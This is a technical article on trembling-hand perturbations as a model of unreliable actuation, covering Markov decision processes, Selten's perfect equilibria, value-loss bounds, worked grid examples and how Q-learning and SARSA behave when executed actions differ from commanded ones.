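# Trembling-hand perturbations as a model of unreliable actuation in reinforcement learning

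## Commanded and executed actions: what the trembling-hand model says

A trembling-hand perturbation changes a model of decision making so that the action an agent commands is usually, but not always, the one that takes effect. For example, a wheeled robot that commands "left" usually turns left, but occasionally a motor misfires and it rolls straight on. The idea originated in game theory in 1975. Researchers now also use it in robotics and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do from rewards. In both fields, it describes unreliable actuation, where actuation is the step from a command to its effect.

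The model extends the standard account of sequential decision-making with only a table of probabilities and one number that limits how bad those probabilities can be.

### Choice with perfect execution

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states (such as the robot's possible positions), a set of actions, transition probabilities and rewards. P(s' | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s' when the agent executes action a in state s, and r(s, a) is the expected reward for doing so. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ satisfies 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

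A policy is a rule that selects an action in each state. Its value in a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onward. The highest achievable value, V, satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) V(s') ]

The value V of a state is the largest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value that any action there can give. V appears on both sides of this equation, which has exactly one solution. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly, starting from any guess, converges to that solution because each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. A policy that takes a maximising action in every state is optimal, and it needs neither memory nor randomness.

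Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, applies the equation to a corridor of three cells, L, M and R. The robot can step left or right, entering R earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, and γ is 0.9. If every step succeeded, M would be worth 1 and L would be worth 0.9. But the floor is slippery, so a step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. The equation at M becomes V(M) = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V(M), so M is worth 0.976, and the same calculation for L gives 0.857. Both values are lower only because failed steps delay the reward.

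### The execution channel

The slippery corridor hides the failure inside the transition probabilities, where nothing separates a bad motor from a bad floor. The trembling-hand model takes the failure out and gives it a table of its own. Start from the nominal MDP, the problem with perfect execution. Then add an execution channel G(b | s, a), the probability that action b runs when the agent commands a in state s. For each state and command the entries sum to one, and they obey a single condition:

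G(a | s, a) ≥ 1 − ε for every state s and action a

A tremble is a step on which the executed action differs from the commanded one. The tremble rate ε is an upper bound on the probability of a tremble at any one step. The keep probability is the probability that the executed action matches the commanded one, so it is at least 1 − ε.

A step now has two stages. The policy selects a, and the executed action b comes from the distribution G(· | s, a). The next state then comes from P(· | s, b), and the reward is r(s, b). The command touches the world only through b. Averaging over the possible values of b gives the transition probabilities and rewards that the agent in fact faces:

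P_G(s' | s, a) = Σ_b G(b | s, a) P(s' | s, b)

r_G(s, a) = Σ_b G(b | s, a) r(s, b)

P_G and the new rewards define another MDP. P_G is a probability distribution over s' because its entries are nonnegative and, after swapping the order of the two sums, its total over s' reduces to Σ_b G(b | s, a), which is one. The new rewards are weighted averages of the old ones, so they stay within the same bounds. Both the transitions and the rewards depend only on the current state and command. The perturbed MDP has the same states, actions and discount factor as the nominal one, and every theorem about MDPs applies to it. Anyone who knows G and can solve the nominal problem can solve the perturbed one with the same algorithm.

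That derivation assumes that, given the state and the command, the tremble does not depend on what happened earlier. A motor that jams and stays jammed violates this assumption unless the state records the jam.

The corridor fits the model if "stay" is added to the list of actions. A channel that runs the commanded step with probability 0.8 and "stay" with probability 0.2 reproduces Garrido-Merchán's numbers exactly. If the tremble rate stays at 0.2 but the replacement is the opposite step (with a wall to the left of L), solving the two equations again gives lower values, 0.950 at M and 0.834 at L. The rest of the table therefore determines how much a tremble lowers the values, since ε limits only how often trembles occur.

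Versions of the channel differ in what it may depend on. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Finite Reliability Representations*, a paper on how finely a noisy system needs to track its own uncertainty, let the executed action depend only on the command and average rewards and transitions as above. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Trembling-Hand Problem for LTLf Planning*, let it depend on the state as well. In their example, a state has three available actions, and the intended one occurs with probability 0.9 and the other two with probabilities 0.04 and 0.06. They insist that the error lies in the agent, which instructs the wrong action, and not in the environment, which faithfully carries out whatever it receives. In an ordinary MDP, both interpretations give the same P_G. The distinction matters in their second setting, where the environment may respond adversarially, because the model must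 then separate the agent's errors, which have known probabilities, from adversarial responses, which do not.

The formula for r_G bases the reward on the executed action rather than the commanded one. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026), which studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which intended moves sometimes flip, does the same. If sending a command uses power, a designer can penalize the command itself by adding a term that depends on a, and the result is still an MDP.

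### Selten's perturbed games

In a game, each player's payoff depends on what all the players do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. Some equilibria still seem wrong because they rely on a threat or other choice that would be foolish if play ever reached it. The player who plans that choice loses nothing only because play never reaches it.

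Reinhard Selten tried to exclude such cases in 1965 with a notion of "perfect" equilibrium. He gave a new definition in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (Selten, 1975). In the abstract, he admits that the old definition did not remove all the difficulties, says his earlier use of the word "perfect" was "premature", and renames the old notion "subgame perfect".

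The new definition lets the players slip, so that no part of the game is out of reach. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, a handbook survey, sets out the construction. At each decision point a player suffers "momentary insanity" with a small probability ε, and the choice then comes from a mistake distribution σ that gives every option some positive chance. A player who intends the strategy x in fact plays

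(1 − ε) x + ε σ

Mistakes at different points are independent, and the mistake probability ε does not depend on what the player intended. Players take these mistakes into account when they form their intentions. An equilibrium of the original game is perfect if, for at least one sequence of mistake distributions, it is the limit of equilibria of the perturbed games as ε goes to zero.

A two-by-two game from Garrido-Merchán shows a tremble removing an equilibrium. Both players receive the same payoff:

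| | Column plays c | Column plays d |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a** | 1 | 0 |
| **Row plays b** | 1 | 1 |

The pair (a, c) gives both players 1 and is an equilibrium, because neither can do better by switching alone. Now suppose Column's hand trembles, so that an intended c comes out as d with probability 0.01. Row then expects 0.99 from a and 1.00 from b, and switches to b. The pair (b, d) fails for the same reason with the players' roles swapped, which leaves (b, c). Any positive tremble rate would have the same effect, because b weakly dominates a, meaning that it never gives Row less than a and sometimes gives more. For two-player games in which each side moves once and simultaneously, van Damme reports that the perfect equilibria are exactly the equilibria in which nobody plays a weakly dominated strategy.

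Row in this example accounts for Column's possible mistakes, but an MDP has no second player. Selten's treatment of games with several moves provides the link to a single agent, because players in those games must also account for their own later mistakes. In an example from Van Damme, player 1 either makes the next choice or passes it to player 2. Player 1 earns 1 if the choice is right and nothing if it is wrong, whoever makes it. Passing is sensible if player 1 expects to err more often than player 2. A planner that sends a clumsy robot the long way round a ledge similarly accounts for the robot's own later mistakes.

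In the notation of the execution channel, Selten's mixture runs action b with probability εσ(b), plus a further 1 − ε if b is the intended action. The mathematics carries over directly, but the purpose differs. Selten uses trembles to choose among equilibria, so he takes ε to zero and need not assume that players slip at any particular rate. An engineer holds ε fixed because it describes a machine. If a gripper picks the wrong object one time in fifty, its tremble rate is 0.02, and the engineer wants the policy that performs best at that rate. Garrido-Merchán grades the match between trembling-hand perfection and robustness to execution noise as a "structural analogy", the weakest of three grades, below a theorem and an identity. That grade seems right, because a perfect equilibrium has to withstand some sequence of trembles that shrinks to zero, whereas a policy on hardware has to do well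 under one channel whose trembles do not vanish.

*Detecting an Odd Restless Markov Arm with a Trembling Hand* (Karthik and Sundaresan, 2020) uses the trembling hand in both ways. A decision maker observes several random processes, one at a time, to find the one that behaves differently. The problem is motivated by visual search, where a person's gaze sometimes lands beside the intended spot. The decision maker observes the intended process with probability 1 − ε and one picked uniformly from all of them with probability ε. For a fixed positive ε, Karthik and Sundaresan find a lower limit on the search time and strategies that come arbitrarily close to it. For the case without trembling, they follow Selten and let ε shrink to zero. The limit exists, but they proved only an inequality between it and the value at ε = 0, leaving open whether the two are equal. In a problem like this, one therefore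 cannot assume that a model with a very small ε is a good substitute for one with ε = 0.

### Why the keep probability must be high

Nothing in the algebra so far requires ε to be small. What a small ε protects is the meaning of a command.

In a symmetric channel with two actions, each command produces the other action with probability ε. At ε = 1/2, both actions are equally likely whatever the command, so the agent's choice has no effect. Above 1/2, each command is more likely to produce the other action, and swapping the command labels reduces the flip probability to 1 − ε. A channel with ε = 0.9, for example, becomes one with ε = 0.1. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* therefore restricts its flip probability to values below one half.

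With more actions the threshold moves. Let q(b) be the worth of actually executing b in the present state: its reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads, with those later values held fixed. Commanding a is then worth Q(a) = Σ_b G(b | s, a) q(b). Suppose there are n actions, and that a tremble, which occurs with probability exactly ε, is equally likely to produce any of the other n − 1. Then

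Q(a) = [1 − εn/(n − 1)] q(a) + [ε/(n − 1)] Σ_b q(b)

The last term is the same for every command, so the channel multiplies the gap between any two actions by 1 − εn/(n − 1). The ranking is preserved exactly when this factor is positive, that is, when ε < (n − 1)/n. The threshold is 1/2 for two actions, 3/4 for four and 0.9 for ten. With four actions and a tremble rate of 0.3, every gap shrinks to 60 per cent of its original size, but the ranking stays the same. At the threshold, every command produces a uniformly random action. Above it, the ranking reverses, and with more than two actions, remapping the commands cannot correct this. Even at ε = 1, the agent can only rule out one action, and the executed action is drawn uniformly from the others.

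(Some channels, like Karthik and Sundaresan's, draw the replacement from all n actions, the commanded one included. The true frequency of trembles is then only ε(n − 1)/n, and the ranking survives any ε below 1. It is the same condition in different units.)

Even thresholds as high as 3/4 or 0.9 should not reassure anyone much, because they apply to a single step with later values held fixed. Trembles at later steps change those values, so the best action to execute at ε = 0.05 can differ from the best one at ε = 0. For example, the path along the ledge is the shortest, but it is no longer the best once the robot might step off it.

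The thresholds also depend entirely on the channel being even. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 0.995 and 0. The command for the first produces the third with probability ε, and the other two commands never fail. At ε = 0.01, the first command is worth 0.99 and the second is still worth 0.995, so their order reverses. For any smaller ε, the order still reverses if the first two actions are close enough in value. The block-moving robot of Yu and colleagues has an uneven channel, because commands to move a block can fail but the command to do nothing never does.

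What protects a ranking under an arbitrary channel is a clear lead. Write D for the difference between the best and worst values of q, and g for the lead of the best action over its closest rival. A tremble on the best command loses at most D, and a tremble on a rival's command can at most lift it to the top value. Working through both worst cases, the best action stays the best command whenever

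g > εD/(1 − ε)

At ε = 0.01, a lead of just over one per cent of the spread is enough. At ε = 0.2, the lead must be a quarter of the spread, and at ε = 1/2 it would have to exceed the entire spread, which is impossible. So if the engineer knows only the tremble rate and not the shape of the channel, the limit is again one half, however many actions there are, and a comfortable margin requires a keep probability well above one half.

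### Worn actuators and distinguishable commands

The factor 1 − εn/(n − 1) has a second reading, which does not involve rewards at all. Yoon and Kim measure how far apart two commands a and a' are in execution by

d(a, a') = ½ Σ_b |G(b | a) − G(b | a')|

The total variation distance d between the channel's rows for two commands is 1 when the executed action always reveals which command the agent gave, and 0 when it gives no information about the command. If the two commands are equally likely, an observer who sees only the executed action can guess the command correctly with probability at most (1 + d)/2. For two actions and a symmetric channel, d equals 1 − 2ε, so it is 0.98 at a tremble rate of 0.01, 0.8 at 0.1, and 0 at 0.5. For n actions, when a tremble picks each of the other actions with equal probability and ε is below the threshold, d equals 1 − εn/(n − 1), which is the same factor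 by which the value gaps shrink.

Their theorem shows that adding a second source of error to an actuator never makes any pair of commands easier to tell apart. The second source, such as a worn gearbox, may turn the action that leaves the first channel into a different one. The proof tracks the difference between the two commands' rows. The new difference is the old one averaged through the second channel, and in that averaging positive and negative parts can cancel but cannot grow. A downstream device that works only from the executed action therefore cannot restore a distinction that the actuator has lost, so a repair needs access to the command or the actuator itself.

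The theorem covers errors stacked on earlier errors, not every pair of channels with different tremble rates. It also does not imply that the choice between two commands matters less as the hardware decays, a reading Yoon and Kim warn against. In the three-action example, raising ε from 0 to 0.1 turns the first command's lead of 0.005 over the second into a deficit of 0.095, nineteen times the original gap. The two commands remain perfectly distinguishable throughout, since they never produce the same action. The difference in worth between two commands is at most d(a, a') times D, so they are worth the same when d(a, a') is zero.

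### Four kinds of guarantee

From a bound on the tremble rate, or from the whole channel, researchers have derived four kinds of guarantee:

- **A bound on lost value.** This is the most that a policy designed for perfect execution can lose at tremble rate ε. It matters even for good hardware, because a run of 100 steps at ε = 0.01 has only a 37 per cent chance of containing no tremble.
- **An optimal plan for known errors.** When the whole table G is known, a planner can compute the policy with the best chance of reaching its goal, as Yu and colleagues do.
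- **A worst-case value.** This is what a policy can still earn when trembles are adversarial, meaning that the replacement is the worst action available. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) introduced the version in which an adversary takes over with a fixed probability.
- **A sample count.** This is the amount of experience that suffices to learn a near-optimal worst-case policy when the transition probabilities are unknown, the concern of *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023).

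## A robot crossing a slippery grid: what a small tremble rate costs

How much harm a tremble does depends on where the wrong action leads. A tremble wastes a step when the robot is between two walls, but it can wreck the robot beside a drop. The grid below has both kinds of place and is small enough to solve by hand. A tremble rate under one per cent is enough to change the best route through it.

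### The ledge and the detour

A robot can reach its charging point by two routes. The short one is a ledge of ten cells, with a wall on the left and a drop on the right. The other is a passage of twelve cells with walls on both sides. The robot has four actions (forward, left, right and stay) and commands "forward" at every step. With probability ε the command trembles, and the robot instead takes one of the other three actions with equal probability. Moving into a wall or staying leaves the robot where it was. On the ledge, "right" takes it over the edge, so a third of the trembles there end in a fall. A fall delays the robot by 100 steps, the time someone needs to fetch it and return it to the cell it fell from.

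Let c be the expected number of steps needed to get past one ledge cell. The robot always spends one step. With probability ε it fails to advance and faces the same cell again, and with probability ε/3 it also pays for a fall:

c = 1 + εc + (ε/3) × 100

Solving for c and multiplying by ten gives the cost of crossing the ledge. The robot cannot fall in the passage, so each of its twelve cells costs 1/(1 − ε).

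Ledge: (10 + 1000ε/3) / (1 − ε)

Detour: 12 / (1 − ε)

The denominators match, so the ledge is better only while 1000ε/3 is below 2. The two routes are equally good at ε = 0.006 (0.6 per cent), and the detour is better above that rate.

| Tremble rate | Expected steps, ledge | Expected steps, detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.001 | 10.3 | 12.0 |
| 0.006 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| 0.01 | 13.5 | 12.1 |
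| 0.05 | 28.1 | 12.6 |

The crossover equals the extra length of the detour divided by the product of the number of ledge cells, the share of trembles that cause a fall, and the penalty for a fall. If that penalty were 1,000 steps, the crossover would drop to 0.06 per cent with the same motor. Whether an actuator is reliable enough therefore depends on the task as well as the actuator's error rate.

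Practice problems in reinforcement learning use similar numbers. CliffWalking, described in EnvPool's *toy text* documentation, penalizes the agent 1 for each step and 100 for stepping off the cliff. It also sends the agent back to the start after a fall. Adding that rule to the grid here would move the crossover only to about 0.57 per cent. In Williams College's *Project 3*, a programming assignment, a narrow bridge over a chasm leads to the larger of two rewards. At the default noise of 0.2, the optimal policy does not cross, and students must change either the noise or the discount factor so that the agent tries to cross.

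### High probability per step is not high probability per task

A keep probability of 0.99 applies to a single step. Over T steps, the chance of no tremble can be as low as (1 − ε)ᵀ, which is close to e^(−εT) when ε is small. For 100 steps, this is about 37 per cent at ε = 0.01 and about 90 per cent at ε = 0.001. At the lower rate, it falls to about 37 per cent over 1,000 steps. For a 99 per cent chance of no tremble in 100 steps, the tremble rate has to be about one in ten thousand.

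How much a small tremble rate matters depends on what a single tremble does. At ε = 0.01, about 11 per cent of trips through the walled passage contain a tremble, but the average trip grows by only 0.12 steps. On the ledge at the crossover rate, about 94 per cent of crossings contain no tremble, and only 2 per cent include a fall. But each fall carries a penalty of 100 steps, so falls add an average of two steps per crossing, which cancels the ledge's entire advantage.

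### The most that a fixed policy can lose

An engineer who knows ε but not the map needs a bound that holds wherever the trembles lead. To derive one, we assume that the policy is fixed and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. We then compare two copies of the robot that start in the same state, one with perfect execution and one that trembles. Both get the same random draws, a construction called a coupling, so they behave identically and earn the same rewards until the second one trembles. In the worst case, from that step on, the perfect copy earns 1 at every step and the other earns 0.

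Counting steps from zero, the rewards at step t can differ only if a tremble has occurred by then, including at step t itself. The probability of that is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^(t+1). Discounting and adding up gives

loss ≤ Σ_t γᵗ [1 − (1 − ε)^(t+1)] = 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε)/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

and putting the two fractions over a common denominator gives

loss ≤ ε / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − ε))] ≤ ε/(1 − γ)²

The last step holds because 1 − γ(1 − ε) is at least 1 − γ. If rewards span a range R instead of 1, both bounds are multiplied by R.

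*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves the sharper bound for any two MDPs whose rewards and transitions differ by limited amounts. It improves on the simulation lemma, a standard tool for bounding the error an agent can make by relying on an imperfect model. For trembles, the older lemma gives exactly ε/(1 − γ)². Its proof adds another ε of misplaced probability at every step, even for runs that have already gone wrong, so the total can exceed one.

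The difference between the two bounds matters for long tasks. With γ = 0.99, no policy can have a return above 100, so it can lose at most 100. At ε = 0.001 the sharper bound is 9.1 and the simpler one is 10. At ε = 0.01 they are 50 and 100. At ε = 0.05 they are 84 and 500, and the simpler bound is useless because it exceeds the largest possible loss.

The sharper bound cannot be improved without more information, because a simple robot's loss can equal it. Suppose the robot hangs from a hook and earns 1 for every step on which it holds on. If it lets go, it earns nothing on that step or afterwards. Always holding on is worth 1/(1 − γ) with perfect execution. With trembles, its value V satisfies V = (1 − ε)(1 + γV), and the loss equals the bound. Lobel and Parr, whose tightness example has the same structure, interpret the effect as heavier discounting. A discount factor γ has the same effect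 as a probability 1 − γ that the run ends at each step, and trembles raise that probability to 1 − γ(1 − ε).

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes this tightness as a reason to improve simulator training rather than look for a sharper analysis. For a robot with a fixed tremble rate, it is also useful to know where the trembles lead and whether the robot can recover, because the walled passage and the hook can have the same ε but losses at opposite extremes.

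### Deploying the plan made for perfect execution

The bound also limits regret, which here means the value of the best policy for the trembling robot minus the value, on that same robot, of the policy that is optimal for perfect execution. For two MDPs in general, Lobel and Parr bound regret by twice the loss bound, since the model's value estimates may be wrong for both policies.

With trembles, once is enough. A tremble only ever substitutes an action that the robot could have commanded. Whatever policy the trembling robot follows, a perfect robot could therefore reproduce its behaviour by choosing actions at random with the right probabilities. No policy on a perfect robot beats the nominal optimum, so no policy on a trembling robot does either. The regret is then at most what the nominal plan itself loses, and the coupling argument has already limited that. (A general modelling error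 has no such ceiling, because the real world may offer something better than the model does.)

At ε = 0.005, the nominal plan along the ledge takes 11.7 steps on average instead of 10, a loss of 1.7 steps, but its regret is zero because the ledge is still the better route. At ε = 0.05, its regret is 15.4 steps, more than the whole trip takes with perfect execution. The regret is this large at a tremble rate of only one in twenty because one wrong action adds as many steps as ten clean crossings.

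The ledge problem has no discount factor because the robot walks until it arrives, and this changes the form of the guarantee. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (Tarbouriech, Pirotta and colleagues, 2021) gives a simulation lemma for such problems. Discounting keeps every value finite, but without it a large enough error in the model could mean that the robot never arrives. In place of 1/(1 − γ), the lemma measures the length of the task by the policy's largest expected cost from any state, divided by the smallest cost of a step.

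To apply the lemma to the ledge, treat a fall as a chain of 100 recovery states that each take one step. The worst starting point is then 110 steps from the goal, so the lemma guarantees that the robot arrives if ε is at most 1/110, or about 0.9 per cent. At ε = 0.001, it limits the expected number of steps by the ledge route to 14.4. The true figure is 10.3, so the bound is valid but too loose to show that the ledge is faster than the detour, at 12.0 steps.

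### Planning with the trembles included

An engineer who knows the whole execution channel can plan for it instead of bounding the damage. The simplest case is a tremble that draws its replacement uniformly from all the actions, including the commanded one. With q(s, a) again the worth of actually executing a in state s, later values included, the Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = (1 − ε) max_a q(s, a) + ε mean_b q(s, b)

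The robot gets the value of the best action with probability 1 − ε and the average value over all actions with probability ε. Value iteration still solves the problem, and each pass takes hardly any more computation than in the problem without trembles.

The mean is the same whatever the robot commands, so the robot still commands the action with the highest q. Trembles make it cautious only by changing the cell values. The average at every ledge cell includes a fall, which lowers that cell's value and, in turn, the value of entering the ledge from the fork, so the robot turns into the passage there. A robot already halfway along the ledge still commands "forward". A quarter of the random draws return the commanded action, so the robot actually trembles at a rate of 3ε/4, and the crossover appears at ε = 0.008 in this equation instead of 0.006.

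Replacing the mean with a minimum gives the worst-case Bellman equation, which assumes that every tremble on the ledge causes a fall. The crossover then drops to 0.2 per cent. If an agent learns the values by trial and error, they may or may not account for trembles, depending on its learning rule. The algorithms SARSA and Q-learning differ in this respect.

### FrozenLake, where commands usually fail

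FrozenLake, the best-known slippery grid in reinforcement learning, does not fit the trembling-hand model. An agent crosses a four-by-four sheet of ice with four holes, and earns 1 for reaching the far corner and nothing otherwise. The *Frozen Lake* documentation page of Gymnasium, a widely used library of test problems, says that by default the intended move and the two perpendicular moves each happen with probability 1/3. The tremble rate is therefore 2/3. The optional slippery version of CliffWalking in EnvPool follows the same rule.

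The command "left" produces a move left, up or down with equal probability, and never right, so the agent controls only which direction it rules out.

Good play on this grid therefore looks strange. *FrozenLake v1 DP demo*, a worked solution in code, computes an optimal policy that reaches the goal with probability of about 0.82 and averaged 0.77 over 100 test runs. Its first command is "left", into the wall. The agent stays put two times out of three and otherwise slides down, which is where it needs to go. Beside a hole, the policy commands the direction directly away from it, so the agent cannot fall in. The agent risks a fall only in the one cell with a hole on either side.

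A robot with perfect motors following the same policy would push against the wall and never leave the first cell. The policy depends on the slips, so a high score on default FrozenLake doesn't show that a policy can cope with occasional trembles. Users have been able to adjust the success rate since Gymnasium version 1.2.1, released on 23 September 2025, according to its *Release Notes*. Setting the rate to 0.99 gives each perpendicular move a probability of 0.005, and that grid does satisfy the keep condition with a small ε.

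### When the slip probability is uncertain

So far the engineer has known ε, but hardware tests more often yield only a range. A robust MDP handles this by choosing the policy that does best under the worst transition model in a stated set, called the uncertainty set. Several policies can tie in the worst case, and they may perform very differently in better conditions. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to break these ties. Its motivating example is a drone in uncertain wind. The wind does not depend on the drone's policy, so planning only for the worst wind is needlessly pessimistic.

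Under their criterion, one policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under every transition model in the uncertainty set and strictly better under at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. This requirement resembles the rule that excludes weakly dominated strategies from Selten's perfect equilibria, with the unknown slip probability in place of the other player. Abate and colleagues look for a best-effort policy that is also optimal in the worst case, and they prove that one always exists when the uncertainty in each state is independent of the uncertainty in the others.

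Suppose the engineer knows only that ε lies between 0.001 and 0.006. At the worst rate, 0.006, the ledge and the detour both take 12.1 steps on average, so a worst-case planner may return either. At every lower rate the ledge takes fewer steps, so it strictly dominates the detour and is the only best-effort choice.

Abate and colleagues tested their method on slippery grids of up to 10,000 cells. The agent aims to reach a target in the fewest expected steps. A slip leaves it where it was, and hitting an obstacle sends it back to the start. For each direction, the agent has two versions of the move: one slips with a fixed probability p, and the other with an unknown probability between q and p. The two versions tie in the worst case, where both slip with probability p, but the second may slip less often and never slips more often.

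PRISM, a standard program for analysing such models, mostly kept whichever version came first in the model file. It selected the better version in 21 to 23 per cent of states when that version came second, and in 85 to 90 per cent when it came first. The remedy is a second pass over only the tied policies, which solves for the best case instead of the worst. If this leaves a single policy, that policy is best-effort. With the second pass, PRISM selected the better version in every state. On the largest grids, the extra pass added about 6 seconds to a run of roughly 50. An alternative test compares how quickly each tied policy improves as the slip probability moves away from its worst value. In a separate implementation on grids of up to 900 cells, this test also selected the better version in every state and took less than 10 per cent more time.

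These grids contain exact ties by design, and the method has no effect without a tie. Widening the range of tremble rates on the ledge to 0.001–0.01 makes the detour the only worst-case optimum, and therefore automatically best-effort. If the motor's actual tremble rate is 0.001, the robot walks about 1.7 steps further than necessary on every trip. Abate and colleagues name policies that are nearly optimal in the worst case as a next step. The ledge route would be one of these if the engineer accepted a worst case 1.3 steps longer.

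## Agents that learn while their actions are altered

The engineer in the last section planned with a known map and at least a range for the tremble rate. A learning agent starts with neither and has only a record of the state, action, reward and next state at each step. When a tremble changes the action, the record could contain either the commanded action or the executed one. The designer's choice between them largely determines whether the agent learns to allow for trembles or learns as if they never happened.

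### Two update rules beside a drop

Q-learning and SARSA are the two classic algorithms for learning from such a record. In their usual form, both keep a table of estimates q(s, b), the worth of executing action b in state s, and both adjust one entry after each step. If b ran in s, earned r and led to s', Q-learning makes the change

q(s, b) ← q(s, b) + η [ r + γ max_c q(s', c) − q(s, b) ]

where η is a small step size. SARSA takes its name from the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. It waits to see which action b' runs next, and uses the value of that action instead of the maximum:

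q(s, b) ← q(s, b) + η [ r + γ q(s', b') − q(s, b) ]

The difference matters because a learning agent has to try actions that look bad. The usual method is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value with probability 1 − ε and otherwise draws one uniformly from all its actions, so the trembles come from the agent's own software.

Suppose the four actions in a cell at the edge of a drop are worth 10, 9, 9 and −100, and those in a cell one row inland are worth 9, 8, 8 and 8. Q-learning values a cell by its best action, so it values the edge cell at 10 and the inland cell at 9, and the agent walks along the edge. With ε = 0.1, SARSA passes back on average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−18) = 7.2 for the edge cell, where −18 is the mean of its four action values, and 8.9 for the inland cell, so the agent keeps away from the drop.

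SARSA therefore collects more reward during training, because a Q-learning agent that explores along the edge keeps falling off it. If exploration stops after training, the edge route is better. As with the ledge and the detour, Q-learning's route suits a robot that trembles only while it learns, and SARSA's suits one that goes on trembling.

### Optimising for a fixed amount of noise

Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, turn SARSA's caution into an explicit goal. They fix the exploration rate ε and an exploration policy π₀, which is uniform in the ε-greedy case, and look for the policy that earns the most while that noise continues. This is the same as solving a "surrogate" MDP without noise, whose rewards and transitions are

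r_ε(s, a) = (1 − ε) r(s, a) + ε Σ_b π₀(b | s) r(s, b)

P_ε(s' | s, a) = (1 − ε) P(s' | s, a) + ε Σ_b π₀(b | s) P(s' | s, b)

These are the formulas for the perturbed MDP, applied to a channel that draws its replacement from π₀ whatever the command was.

Two of their results carry over to hardware. The first is that a policy optimised for tremble rate ε never does worse at a lower rate. In every state, its chosen action is at least as good as an average draw from π₀, so shifting probability from the draw to the choice cannot hurt. A robot tuned for a poor motor can thus take a better one without retraining, although some other policy may now be better still. The guarantee fails for Gaussian noise added to a continuous command such as a torque, and Shani and colleagues prove that a counterexample exists. (Gaussian noise is not a tremble in the strict sense, because it alters every command slightly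 instead of replacing a few.)

The second result sharpens the previous section's loss bound by accounting for the states that trembles lead to. Let L be the largest expected loss, over all states, from drawing one action from π₀ and acting perfectly afterward. The noise then lowers the best achievable value by at most εL/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, this bound is 1, compared with 50 for the general bound. For the robot on the hook, if every tremble makes it let go, L is 100 and the new bound is 100, no better than the crude ε/(1 − γ)².

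An agent can learn the surrogate problem in two ways. It can credit the executed action and use (1 − ε) max_c q(s', c) + ε Σ_c π₀(c | s') q(s', c) as the value of the next state, or it can credit the action it chose before the noise and apply the ordinary Q-learning update. The two methods learn different values but rank the actions identically. If the noise is the only source of exploration, the second method might never update the values of other actions, because the agent always chooses the action with the highest current value. For small problems, Shani and colleagues fix this by updating the value of every action in the state whenever π₀ selects the executed action, and they prove that this version converges.

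The main experiment changed only the update rule in Double DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table. It used five Atari games in which one wrong move can end the run, with ε set to 0.01 in training and 0.001 in testing. Crediting the chosen action raised the test score from 9,049 to 12,846 in Riverraid and from 1,720 to 2,686 in Frostbite, but barely changed it in Breakout (402 to 392). Crediting the executed action, with the corrected next-state value, gave 9,491 in Riverraid and 1,638 in Frostbite, close to the unmodified program's scores. Since both methods have the same best policy in theory, their scores must differ because of how the networks learn, which the theory does not cover. The Atari program also used the simple update, without the repair.

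They report a similar pattern on six simulated bodies with Gaussian noise. Crediting the chosen action raised the training reward on all six, for instance from 2,255 to 3,848 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner.

Allowing for noise can also make an agent too cautious. In a maze where a narrow passage along a cliff leads to the goal, the best policy at ε = 0.3 is to stay on the near side of the passage and collect tiny rewards. Reducing ε to 0.1 in the passage and the two cells around it improved the results, but the designer had to know where the danger was.

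### Which action gets the credit

Exploration noise is a simple case because the replacement action does not depend on the commanded one. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, allow almost any alteration. Their modified-action MDP is an ordinary MDP with an added function P_A(b | π, s), the probability that action b runs in state s when the agent's policy is π. An execution channel is the special case in which P_A(b | π, s) = Σ_a π(a | s) G(b | s, a). In general, the alteration may depend on the entire policy, including its action probabilities in other states.

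Q-learning provably converges to the optimal values of the nominal MDP, however the actions are altered, if it updates the value of the executed action rather than the commanded one. Suppose the agent commands "forward", the motor runs "right", and the robot falls. The update lowers the value of "right", because moving right does lead over the edge, and leaves the value of "forward" unchanged. Trembles change how often each value is updated, but not what it converges to. The proof requires every action to be executed in every state infinitely often, which exploration cannot ensure if the alteration blocks some actions completely.

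Sarsa has two versions when actions can be altered, because "the next action" becomes ambiguous. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the policy, as if it would not be altered. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that is actually executed.

| Learner | Action it credits | Value it uses for the next state | Policy it settles on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | executed | best action | best for perfect execution |
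| Virtual Sarsa | executed | action drawn from the policy | best for perfect execution |
| Empirical Sarsa | executed | action that runs next | allows for later trembles, ignores the present one |
| Q-learning on commands | commanded | best command | best under the trembles |
| Evolution strategy | none | none (compares total rewards) | best under the trembles, if the search finds it |

The entry in the fourth row holds because the perturbed MDP is itself an MDP, which requires the alteration to depend only on the state and the command. The evolution strategy in the last row tries whole policies and moves towards those that get more reward, so it doesn't need to assign credit to individual actions.

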